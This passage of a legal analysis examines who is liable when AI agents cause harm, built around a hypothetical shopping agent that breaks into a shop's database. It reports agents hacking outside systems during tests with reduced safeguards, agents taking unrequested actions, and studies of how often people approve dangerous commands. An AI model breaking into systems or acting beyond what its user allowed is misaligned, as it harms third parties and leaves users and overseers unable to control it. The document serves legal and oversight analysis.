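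Both cases show that unintended damage can violate the statute, but neither shows that an unintended entry can. Morris wrote his program to get into computers he had no right to access, and misjudged only how fast it would spread. Porsche chose to send its update to those cars, whereas OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target.

A prosecutor's best answer is that OpenAI did intend its agents to break into computers, and that the statute does not require the defendant to have a particular computer in mind. But OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test machines, so the entry it intended was lawful. Similarly, someone who shoots at a paper target and hits a passer-by did not intend to shoot anyone, but may still be guilty of a crime because homicide and assault law includes offences of recklessness. Congress wrote no offence of recklessly entering a computer. This is the gap behind Weil's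 warning, at least in the hacking statute, and it is narrower than the phrase "no one could be liable" suggests.

Warnings can make intent easier to prove. Alston & Bird limits its hardest case to agents with no history of similar incidents, and says that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. If OpenAI's leaders had known in July that their agents were attacking outsiders and had let the test continue, a jury could infer that they intended the next attack. OpenAI says they did not know, although one of its teams had seen part of the problem weeks earlier. American courts disagree about whether a prosecutor may combine what different employees knew. Any developer that runs a similar test now will find it much harder to say that nobody expected such attacks, but Ana's position is unchanged because she has run no tests and received no warnings.

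English law reaches a similar position through different rules. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who intends to gain access need not have any particular computer in mind, which would help a prosecutor make the first half of the argument against a developer. But the person must also know that the access is unauthorised. For the offence of impairing a computer, it is enough to be reckless about the impairment, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. A tester who thinks the agent is attacking only test machines does not know that.

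### What the authorities have done

No prosecutor had tested these arguments in court when Cohen and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, decided not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Governments have mostly asked the companies for information instead, but it can be hard to get. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents. Apart from certain kinds of deception, an incident must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage to qualify, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Earlier, in May, its agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems, and OpenAI did not disclose either incident until outside researchers discovered them.

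Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to the company asking, among other things, how it governs decisions to reduce a model's safeguards during tests. That question is useful for the law of intent because someone at each company deliberately chose to reduce the safeguards, even though nobody decided on the attack.

After the false police tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on October 9 to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. The federal hacking statute does not currently make them liable for break-ins that nobody intended.

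The FTC could act under consumer-protection law instead of the hacking statute. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency was investigating possible violations of that law. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A business can deceive consumers without meaning to, so the FTC could act if a company's public statements about its safeguards were misleading, regardless of whether anyone intended the Hugging Face break-in. Ferguson has also suggested that the agency's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, though neither theory would attribute the break-in itself to anyone.

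Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can fine them for negligent violations of the Act as well as intentional ones, so it would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in.

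The companies' best defence may be that the Act's research exemption covers these tests. Some lawyers argue that it does, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The exemption covers research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It therefore fits OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never meant to release, better than a model such as Claude Opus 4.7, which customers could already use. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can reply that this exclusion refers to planned real-world trials, and that they had planned to test in a sealed laboratory. If the Commission accepts this, a developer would be exempt because it meant to contain its agents, even though it failed to.

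## Negligence, product liability and the bills that would change them

A fine from the European Commission would not compensate the shop whose price database Ana's agent broke into. If the shop spent $40,000 on investigators and tighter security, it would have to sue in tort to recover the money. It can often win such a suit without proving that anyone intended the break-in. It could argue that Ana or a company was careless, that one of them is liable for the agent as an employer is for its staff, or that the agent was a defective product.

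### Negligence

In a negligence case the shop must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

Establishing a duty of care would be a problem even if no AI were involved. People generally owe a duty of care to anyone they put at risk of injury or property damage, but American courts are much more reluctant to make them protect strangers from purely financial loss. If a builder carelessly cuts a power cable, nearby businesses usually cannot recover a day's lost sales from him. Ana's agent only read the price list, so the $40,000 loss is probably purely financial too, and the shop would need one of the exceptions courts make to this rule. If the agent had also deleted records, the shop could claim property damage, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

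If the shop gets past this, the court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. Ana bought a commercial product and gave it a price limit, and it is hard to see what else she should have done. The agent provider is more exposed to liability, because it could have made the harness stop and ask before running code against an unfamiliar system. Yao points out that Anthropic's Claude Code may require approval before it runs commands or makes network requests, and that OpenAI's Codex has similar controls, so a provider could hardly claim the precaution was impossible. Against the model developer, the shop would have to argue that better tests would have revealed the model's tendency to break into systems.

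The shop must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the break-in, and that the harm was foreseeable. Yao thinks ordinary negligence law has difficulty with foreseeability here. A developer cannot predict which mistake a model will make, nor a user which route it will take. Yao credits the legal scholar Anat Lior with one answer, that failures of this general kind are foreseeable even when a particular one is not. Courts often reason this way already. For example, a garage that fits bad brakes does not have to foresee exactly what the car will hit. After the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that the whole category was unforeseeable. A provider could reply, though, that those models were taking hacking tests, while its own was buying coffee machines.

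The provider might also argue that the agent's choice broke the chain of causation. Another person's later, deliberate act can sometimes relieve a careless defendant of liability, but usually not when the defendant's carelessness was failing to guard against that act. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. The argument is weak for an AI agent because the agent is not another person, and its bad choices are what the provider should have guarded against.

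The shop may still recover nothing under negligence law, because nobody was negligent if everyone took reasonable care and the break-in happened anyway. The Singapore working group thought this possible in its hypothetical.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule covers the model developer, the agent provider, a business that deploys an agent, and Ana.

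The statute keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant can also present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which lets a jury divide the blame in percentages. An AI system is not a legal person, so the provider presumably cannot ask the jury to assign a share to the agent, but it can ask them to assign some to Ana, or to the shop if the database was badly protected.

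The Senate did not add those exceptions until September. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. In June, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) responded that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and defendants could still rebut it. The Senate added the exceptions anyway, in almost the same words as the objection, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents.

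Supporters wanted to settle the point before companies spent years litigating it. Nobody had yet won a case with the defence, and the only attempt either analysis mentions is Air Canada's. The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that it would not make any claimant's case easier to prove.

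The modest description is more accurate. The statute bars the provider of Ana's agent from arguing to a jury that the agent decided this by itself and is therefore responsible instead of the provider. The provider may still argue that nobody could have foreseen a shopping agent attacking a database, using much of the same evidence. The shop still has to prove that a company was careless.

### Could the agent be an employee?

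Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under such a rule, the shop would not have to prove that the provider designed anything badly.

The scope of employment has limits. In 1834 an English judge said that a master is not liable for a servant who goes "on a frolic of his own", and courts still distinguish a frolic from a detour. A delivery driver who stops for a sandwich is on a detour, and his employer is usually liable if he hits someone. If he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, he is on a frolic and the employer usually isn't liable.

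If software could be Ana's employee, the break-in would look more like a detour, because the agent was apparently looking for a discount for her. She might owe $40,000 for something she never imagined. Yao argues that a user like Ana is closer to someone who hires an independent contractor, because she sets the goal and the agent chooses the method. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' torts.

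Vicarious liability does not produce either result, because it makes one person pay for a tort that another has committed, and software cannot commit a tort because it owes no duties. Desai and Riedl criticise scholars for applying a "duck test", under which software that looks and acts like an agent counts as one in law. Kolt mentions a possible compromise, treating agency as a matter of degree and applying more of its rules as the software becomes more autonomous. For vicarious liability, that would perversely expose Ana to the most liability for the agents she could predict least.

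Companies are still vicariously liable for their employees' negligence. If an engineer at the provider carelessly removed a safeguard, the provider is liable. But the shop has to prove the engineer was negligent, so vicarious liability helps it little.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, takes a position close to employer's liability. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance asks businesses to test their agents, have a person check their decisions and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI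 agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, though the statutes behind it are.

On October 30, 2026, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement through their shared forum, the DRCF. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents such as Ana's. On November 16, the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that launch such products. When Meta brought its assistant Muse to Britain eight days later, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to personal agents, so companies must give users clear information and fair terms.

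This approach helps Ana more than it helps the hacked shop. If the shop's own support agent misled her about returns, the shop could not pass the blame to its software supplier. But nothing in the CMA's guidance makes anyone pay the $40,000, because Ana is not a business and the hacked shop is not a consumer.

### Is an agent a product?

Product liability covers harm from defective products. A product can be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because the whole design is unsafe, or because it lacked an adequate warning. The claimant need not have bought the product. A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can sue the car's maker, and the shop is in a similar position to the pedestrian.

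*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) quotes the Restatement of product liability law, under which a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The shop would have to show that a better agent was feasible, which makes this test close to negligence even though lawyers call product liability strict. Some states also let claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The shop would prefer that test, since consumers don't expect a shopping assistant to break into a database. A failure-to-warn claim would help the shop much less. Even if the provider had warned Ana that her agent might attack websites, the shop would not have seen the warning or been any safer.

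Courts have not settled whether software is a product. Gervais and Nay describe the traditional view, which treated software as information or a service and so largely exempted it from strict liability. Some judges now find that view incomplete. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that the judge ruled only on whether the claims could go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

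That reasoning fits an agent better than a chatbot. The harm in *Garcia* came through words, and the judge had to separate the app's design from its speech. Ana's agent ran code against a database, and the shop's complaint doesn't involve anything the agent said.

If the model came from a different company, that company would call itself a parts supplier. A parts supplier is normally liable only if the part itself was defective or if the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the finished product. The model developer would argue that its model was sound and that the provider gave it unrestricted access to a code terminal, while the provider would respond that a sound model does not break into databases. The shop would probably sue both companies.

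Even if the shop clearly won on these points, it might not recover the $40,000. American product liability law covers injury and damage to other property, but generally not purely financial loss, which is also the obstacle in negligence.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU has settled by legislation whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as one, including AI systems, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. Under the new directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update or another change within its control.

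Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. In technically complex cases, if proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company rebuts the presumption. These rules matter for AI agents because the logs that might explain a bad decision often sit on the provider's servers.

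None of this would help the shop, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. If Ana's agent had wiped her family photographs, she could sue the provider. But in the Singapore hypothetical, where the assistant exposed other customers' files, those customers could not claim under the directive for the exposure alone, because invasion of privacy is not a listed kind of damage. They would have to rely on data-protection law.

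The European Commission also proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A European shop whose database is hacked has to rely on its own country's tort law.

### Sorting the break-in by its log

Yao's paper proposes a way for American courts to divide tort liability without new legislation. A judge would look at the log of the interaction and classify the particular step that did the harm, asking whether:

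- the user had set an overall goal;
- a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connected that goal to the harmful step;
- the step fell within the agent's permissions;
- the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, for instance by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation.

In the break-in case, the log shows that Ana's goal was to buy a coffee machine for under $200. If it also shows that the agent entered the database to find a discount, the break-in was an unauthorised means to that goal. Yao would then apply the contractor comparison, under which Ana is not liable because she neither controlled nor approved the method. The developer or deployer that let the agent attack other systems without a check would be liable instead.

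Suppose instead that the log contains no such chain, and the agent used the shop's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Yao calls this autonomous drift and compares it to an employee's frolic. Ana again owes nothing, but the developer is now strictly liable for a defective design, because it built a system that could abandon its task without checking with anyone.

The paper explains well why Ana, the user, should not pay for a method she never saw, and its reason does not depend on what kind of thing software is. Its argument about the companies is weaker. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the employer is not liable and the employee pays. A program cannot pay, so Yao has to bring in product liability to find someone who can, and the frolic comparison does not support that step. Strict liability for design is also less strict than it sounds, since many courts would still require the shop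 to show a reasonable alternative design. And the shop loses $40,000 whether the agent was mining cryptocurrency or looking for discounts, so it is not obvious why the mining should give it an easier case.

Drift of that kind may also be rare. Gervais and Nay ran an experiment in which an agent had to build a small web server despite deliberate faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. In 50 trials, it kept changing its methods but never replaced the goal. It succeeded most often when all the faults were active at once, because it dropped its original approach and invented another. The experiment covered only one coding task, and long conversations like the one in *Garcia* may go differently, but it suggests that an agent facing an obstacle is more likely to change its method than its goal. If so, most break-ins would fall under Yao's contractor comparison, where the shop has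 to show that the company left out a reasonable safeguard.

### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has always been more than a description of someone's mental state, because courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's act as intentional for a particular legal purpose before attributing it to a person or company. The agent is a "phantom" because it has legal effects but cannot be responsible for them.

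They propose five factors for deciding when to do this, which Lee and colleagues summarise. The factors apply to the break-in roughly as follows.

| Factor | Ana's break-in |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: the gap between what a person directed and what the agent did | Very wide |
| Persistence towards a goal despite obstacles | Strong, if the agent tried other ways to find a discount first |
| Whether the design encouraged people to rely on the agent | Weak, because the shop never relied on it |
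| Opacity: how hard it is to explain the behaviour | Depends on the logs |
| Setting: high-risk uses or vulnerable users | Weak, because this was ordinary shopping |

A judge who found the first two decisive could treat the break-in as an intentional interference with the shop's computers. This would allow a claim for trespass to chattels, which requires more than carelessness. The judge would still have to decide whether the intention belongs to Ana or to a company, and the five factors alone don't settle this because they describe the agent and its setting. The company is the better defendant, since it decided what the agent could do and Ana could not have known. Even then, the shop might lose in California, because reading a price list may not do enough harm. The state's supreme court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that this tort requires some harm to the computer system or its functioning.

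The argument relies heavily on an imperfect comparison with corporations. A corporation's intent normally comes from its employees, but none of the provider's employees wanted the break-in, so the court would be creating an intent instead of transferring one. That may be acceptable when the only question is who pays. It would be much harder to defend in a criminal trial, where Gervais and Nay propose only a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences.

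A court could use a simpler test and ask whether a human assistant who did the same thing would have acted unreasonably. A human who broke into a database to save a customer some money plainly would have. The company would then answer for the agent's unreasonable act, and the shop would not have to examine how the company built the agent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, cited by Gervais and Nay, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and point out that the law can either ascribe an intention to such actors or hold them to a standard of behaviour such as reasonableness. The test takes the second approach. American courts do not currently apply it, because it amounts to vicarious liability for software.

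### The bills in Congress

Stanciuc reports that current law is unclear on whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is liable for harm an agent causes. Most of the proposals before Congress would hold the developer liable, but they differ in how much a claimant would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who answers | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Product liability for unsafe design, poor warnings and broken express warranties | Senate bill from September 2025 |
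| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills | Senate bill |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability for harm even if the developer took reasonable care | House draft from October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model | Those who build or run highly autonomous, general and capable systems | Strict liability, with each company liable for the whole loss | Policy proposal, not a bill |

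None of these bills is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act about two weeks after parents told a Senate hearing about chatbots and their children's deaths. Its main effect would be to classify AI systems as products under federal law, as the EU has done. Supporters say that AI companies should face the same lawsuits as the makers of cars and toys, and will design more carefully if they do. The usual objection is that a general-purpose model has far more uses than a car or a toy, so a jury will find it hard to say what a safe design would have been. That objection has little force in the case of Ana's break-in, because an approval screen is a specific alternative design that a jury can understand.

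Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy is narrower and fits the break-in more closely. The shop would have to show that the developer failed to place reasonable limits on the model's hacking ability. Developers will reply that security researchers need the same ability to find and repair weaknesses, so a limit that protects the shop from Ana's agent may also deprive the shop of a useful defence. A court would have to decide how much hacking ability is reasonable and for whom. The bill also focuses on the developer's model, although the provider may have been the company that could most easily have stopped this agent.

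Under Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act draft, a developer whose model caused harm would pay however careful it had been, so there would be no need to argue about reasonableness. This covers the case the Singapore group could not resolve, in which everyone takes care and the break-in happens anyway. The SAFE AI Act draft seems intended to cover the same case. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, reports that it has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its liability rule covers harm to third parties, so it would help the shop but probably not Ana, whose $900 coffee machine is a loss to a user, not a third party.

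The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, would extend liability furthest for the most powerful systems. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes treating their development and operation as abnormally dangerous, as American courts already treat blasting with explosives. Any company responsible for such a system could have to pay the victim's whole loss. Developers could avoid this liability by building systems that are weaker, narrower or less autonomous. Whether a shopping agent would qualify is debatable, because it has a narrow job but may run on one of the most capable general models.

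The main argument for strict liability is that it is fairer to people like the shop's owner, who did not choose the agent, cannot inspect it and earn nothing from it. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy made a similar point about AB 316, writing that those who reap the benefits of AI must accept the risks. Opponents object that a developer would pay for losses no precaution could have prevented, and for the carelessness of providers it does not control. A large company can absorb or insure against such costs, but a small one may have to leave the market.

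The Trump administration's position is less clear. Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called for making creators liable for what they build, which is closer to Trahan's draft than to current law. Under current law, the shop would have to prove that somebody was careless or that the agent was defective, and even then it might not recover its $40,000.

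## Terms of service, approval prompts and records

Ana accepted the provider's terms of service before her agent opened any pages. Those terms divide responsibility between her and the provider, and the large AI companies divide it in much the same way.

### What the user agrees to

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, people who use its agent features are responsible for the agents' actions and for "content they share on your behalf". Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", monitor their accounts and report errors to their bank. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything the service does on her behalf. Google's help page for Chrome's shopping and booking agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, extends the user's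 responsibility to "mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". However, a court might read a help page as a warning rather than part of the contract.

The terms also limit what the company owes if the user sues it, and some require an indemnity. The figures for American consumers come from Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026).

| Company | Most it will owe a consumer | Must a consumer indemnify it? |
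|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No, only businesses and organisations must |
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Yes |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | No, only businesses and organisations must |

Suppose Ana pays $20 a month and has lost $300 on the coffee machine after reselling it. She could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google, or $120 from Anthropic, and only if she first overcame the clauses that offer the service "as is". OpenAI's terms require individual arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days, but they allow claims in small claims court, which is the appropriate place for a claim this size.

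The indemnity could cost Ana far more than the cap. If the hacked shop won its $40,000 from Anthropic, Anthropic could ask her to repay that sum and its legal fees, because she promised to cover losses related to her use of "the Actions". A judge might well refuse to enforce that promise against a consumer who had only asked for a coffee machine.

Businesses get harsher terms in some respects. Under Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, the customer is "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything they do. OpenAI promises to cover its business customers if someone claims that its models' output infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. Its *Service terms* contain no similar promise for an agent that overspends or breaks into a database.

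*Express disclaimer* compares the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok as of April 2026. It comes from Loyal Agents, a project that advocates for providers to accept duties to their users. All four sets of terms put the risk on the user, and none accepts a duty of loyalty. Paying for a better plan makes no real difference. But none of the four expressly denies that the company is the user's legal agent, whereas OpenAI's business agreement does. Ana could therefore still argue that her provider owes her loyalty under agency law.

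### What the terms cannot do

The hacked shop never accepted the provider's terms, so they do not affect its right to sue the provider. The shop cannot enforce them against Ana either. Google's terms, for example, expressly give no rights to third parties.

Consumer law also overrides some clauses. California law governs both Google's and OpenAI's American terms, and under section 1668 of the state's Civil Code a company cannot use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. The section usually leaves intact a cap on claims for ordinary carelessness, which is what Ana would most likely allege. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement to waive the rights it gives consumers, so OpenAI's clause on purchases cannot stop Ana from disputing a debit. But those rights may not cover a purchase by her own agent, as her bank will point out. Bills such as the AI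 LEAD Act would void more of these waivers.

In the EU, a standard term does not bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it heavily disadvantages them. Perhaps for that reason, a section of Google's European terms limits the company's liability only towards businesses and organisations. Anthropic's Irish company still makes European users responsible for "all Actions".

No contract can make a crime lawful or stop a prosecutor from bringing a case. Ana's promise to answer for her agent's actions also does not prove that she had the intent to break in that the federal hacking statute requires.

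### What pressing "approve" does

Many agent products ask the user to approve certain steps before taking them. Google's Chrome agent may hand the final step of a payment over to the user, and it aims to ask before sending messages or submitting forms. In November 2025, the month Amazon sued Perplexity, the company's chief executive announced that Comet would ask permission before sensitive steps and show users what it was doing, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update*.

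Such a prompt is a safety check, because it lets the user refuse, but it also produces evidence that the user made the decision. If Ana had pressed "approve" at each step, most of the disputes over that night would change. She would be the buyer, and she would have chosen to send the accusation against the seller, which makes it much easier to show that she was careless about its truth. Under the reasoning in the Cablevision case, she would have copied the manual, because she pressed the button that made the copy. A prosecutor might also be able to show that she intended to enter the database.

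How much an approval proves about the user's intent depends on what the prompt showed her. If it displayed a line of code and the words "Allow this command?", her approval proves that she pressed a button, but it proves very little about what she meant to do.

### How well people catch bad requests

The largest test so far comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result because in August 2026 it was about to replace most approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated check called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research firm hired to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the firm changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers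 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue seems to explain part of the failure. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not protecting their own files, so real users may be more careful, but Anthropic's usage data suggest that they are still not careful enough. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose their own mode, so differences between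 users may explain some of the gap.

Coders approving commands are a special case. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action let through about 40% of these overreaching actions.

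Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They let through about 60%, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent proposed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval.

In a third group, where a model reviewed each action, about 46% got through, slightly more than when people decided. Automated review did much worse here than in Anthropic's study, probably because it had a different task. A command that wipes a database is dangerous whoever the user is, but a user may welcome an unrequested hotel upgrade. Some of Yan's participants may have approved extra actions because they liked them. A safety researcher would count such an approval as a failure, while a court could treat it as the user's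 consent.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can shield an automated system by absorbing the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation that automation had given them little practice with.

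Approval prompts can put Ana in the same position. A provider could show her a technical request she cannot judge, as the fiftieth prompt of the evening, and later use her approval as evidence in court. The terms make this easier because they already require her to supervise the agent. Google calls monitoring the most important protection against the agent's risks and says its own safeguards are not meant to replace it.

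The reply is that only the user can answer some questions. Only Ana knows whether she would pay $900 for an exceptional coffee machine or wants to accuse a seller of fraud. Software can guess, but a wrong guess costs her money or damages her reputation. Anthropic's figures give this reply some support, since people reject an agent's plans far more often than its individual commands.

The objection and the reply are about different prompts. Asking Ana about a price, a recipient or a purpose gives her a real decision, and it is fair to hold her to her answer. But a prompt about whether a command is safe mostly shifts blame to her, and after publishing the 13.6% figure, Anthropic would find it hard to argue in court that such a prompt was an adequate safeguard.

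Automated checks remove that unfairness, but also the evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. If the check wrongly allows an action, the user is still responsible under the terms, even though nobody approved it. The company recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the log has to show

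Proving who decided a step requires a record of how the agent reached it. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners from October 2026, found that users also want to be able to work out afterwards what happened. A useful log of Ana's night would contain at least the following.

| Record | What it could prove |
|---|---|
| The system prompt and Ana's own words | That she set a $200 limit, and whether the provider had told the agent to hunt for discounts |
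| The pages and messages the agent read | Whether hidden text from an outsider caused the purchase |
| The model's version and settings | Which company's model acted, and whether that version had a known fault |
| Each tool call and its result, with the time | Which systems the agent entered and what it took |
| Each approval, with the exact text on the screen | What Ana agreed to, and what she never saw |

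Nobody can reliably reconstruct these records by running the task again. The same model may respond differently to the same input, the web pages may have changed, and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model.

Whoever holds the log often has a stake in the case. The provider may be a defendant, and its servers may hold the only full copy. Ana has some records of her own. Google's users can see their chats with the agent, and Chrome's history marks the sites it visited, but users can delete both, and the browsing data may be split between their own browser and a remote one. A provider can make tampering visible by computing a digital fingerprint of each entry as the agent works and sending it to an outside party. If someone later edits the entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. This method cannot reveal anything the provider never recorded. A complete log is also a privacy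 risk, since it may include Ana's emails and her address.

Businesses that run many agents have to work out which one acted. Advice on Google Cloud Community, a forum for Google's cloud customers, is to give every agent its own identifier so that staff can trace an action to a particular agent or person. But an outside shop can't use an identifier in a company's internal log to find out who acted.

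### Proving to a website who sent the agent

Amazon complained that Comet looked like an ordinary customer using Chrome. A provider that wants websites to recognise its agent can have the agent sign each web request with a secret cryptographic key. Websites check the signature against a matching public key that the provider publishes. Unlike Chrome's user-agent string, which anyone can copy, the signature can't be produced without the secret key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

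This kind of signature identifies the company, not Ana, and doesn't show what she allowed. It also works better for agents that run on the provider's machines than for agents like Comet, because a determined user could extract a secret key from a program on her own laptop.

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a fuller system in 2025, called authenticated delegation. It extends the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. A website the agent uses receives three linked credentials: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third shows what the user has allowed the agent to do. As with the signed mandates for payments, the shop could then check that Ana had sent the agent and that it was allowed to spend no more than $200.

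Europe is building official certificates of an agent's authority into its digital identity wallets. Rida explains that a website could check such a certificate online, and that courts could not reject it just because it is electronic. Banks, telecoms companies and some other businesses will gradually have to accept the wallets where the law requires strong identification. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments in February 2026 on a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. One topic is how to link an agent's logged actions to the person who authorised them.

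Mandatory identification reduces users' privacy. Today Ana can compare prices at ten shops without giving any of them her name. If her agent had to present her credentials at each one, the shops could combine their records of her or quote her a higher price. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the agent show that it is an agent with a real user behind it, without revealing who the user is. Once Ana logs in to buy something, the shop has her name anyway, so the privacy objection mostly no longer applies.

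Blocking is harder to solve. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon argued that transparency is critical because it protects a company's right to monitor agents and restrict conduct that "degrades the customer shopping experience". Amazon could apply that phrase to an agent that steals passwords or to one that ignores its advertisements. A website may turn away any agent it recognises, so a provider that signs its requests risks losing access that a disguised competitor keeps. Senator Warner's bill would change that for the platforms it covers by requiring them to admit authorised agents.

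## How a share of liability changes spending on oversight

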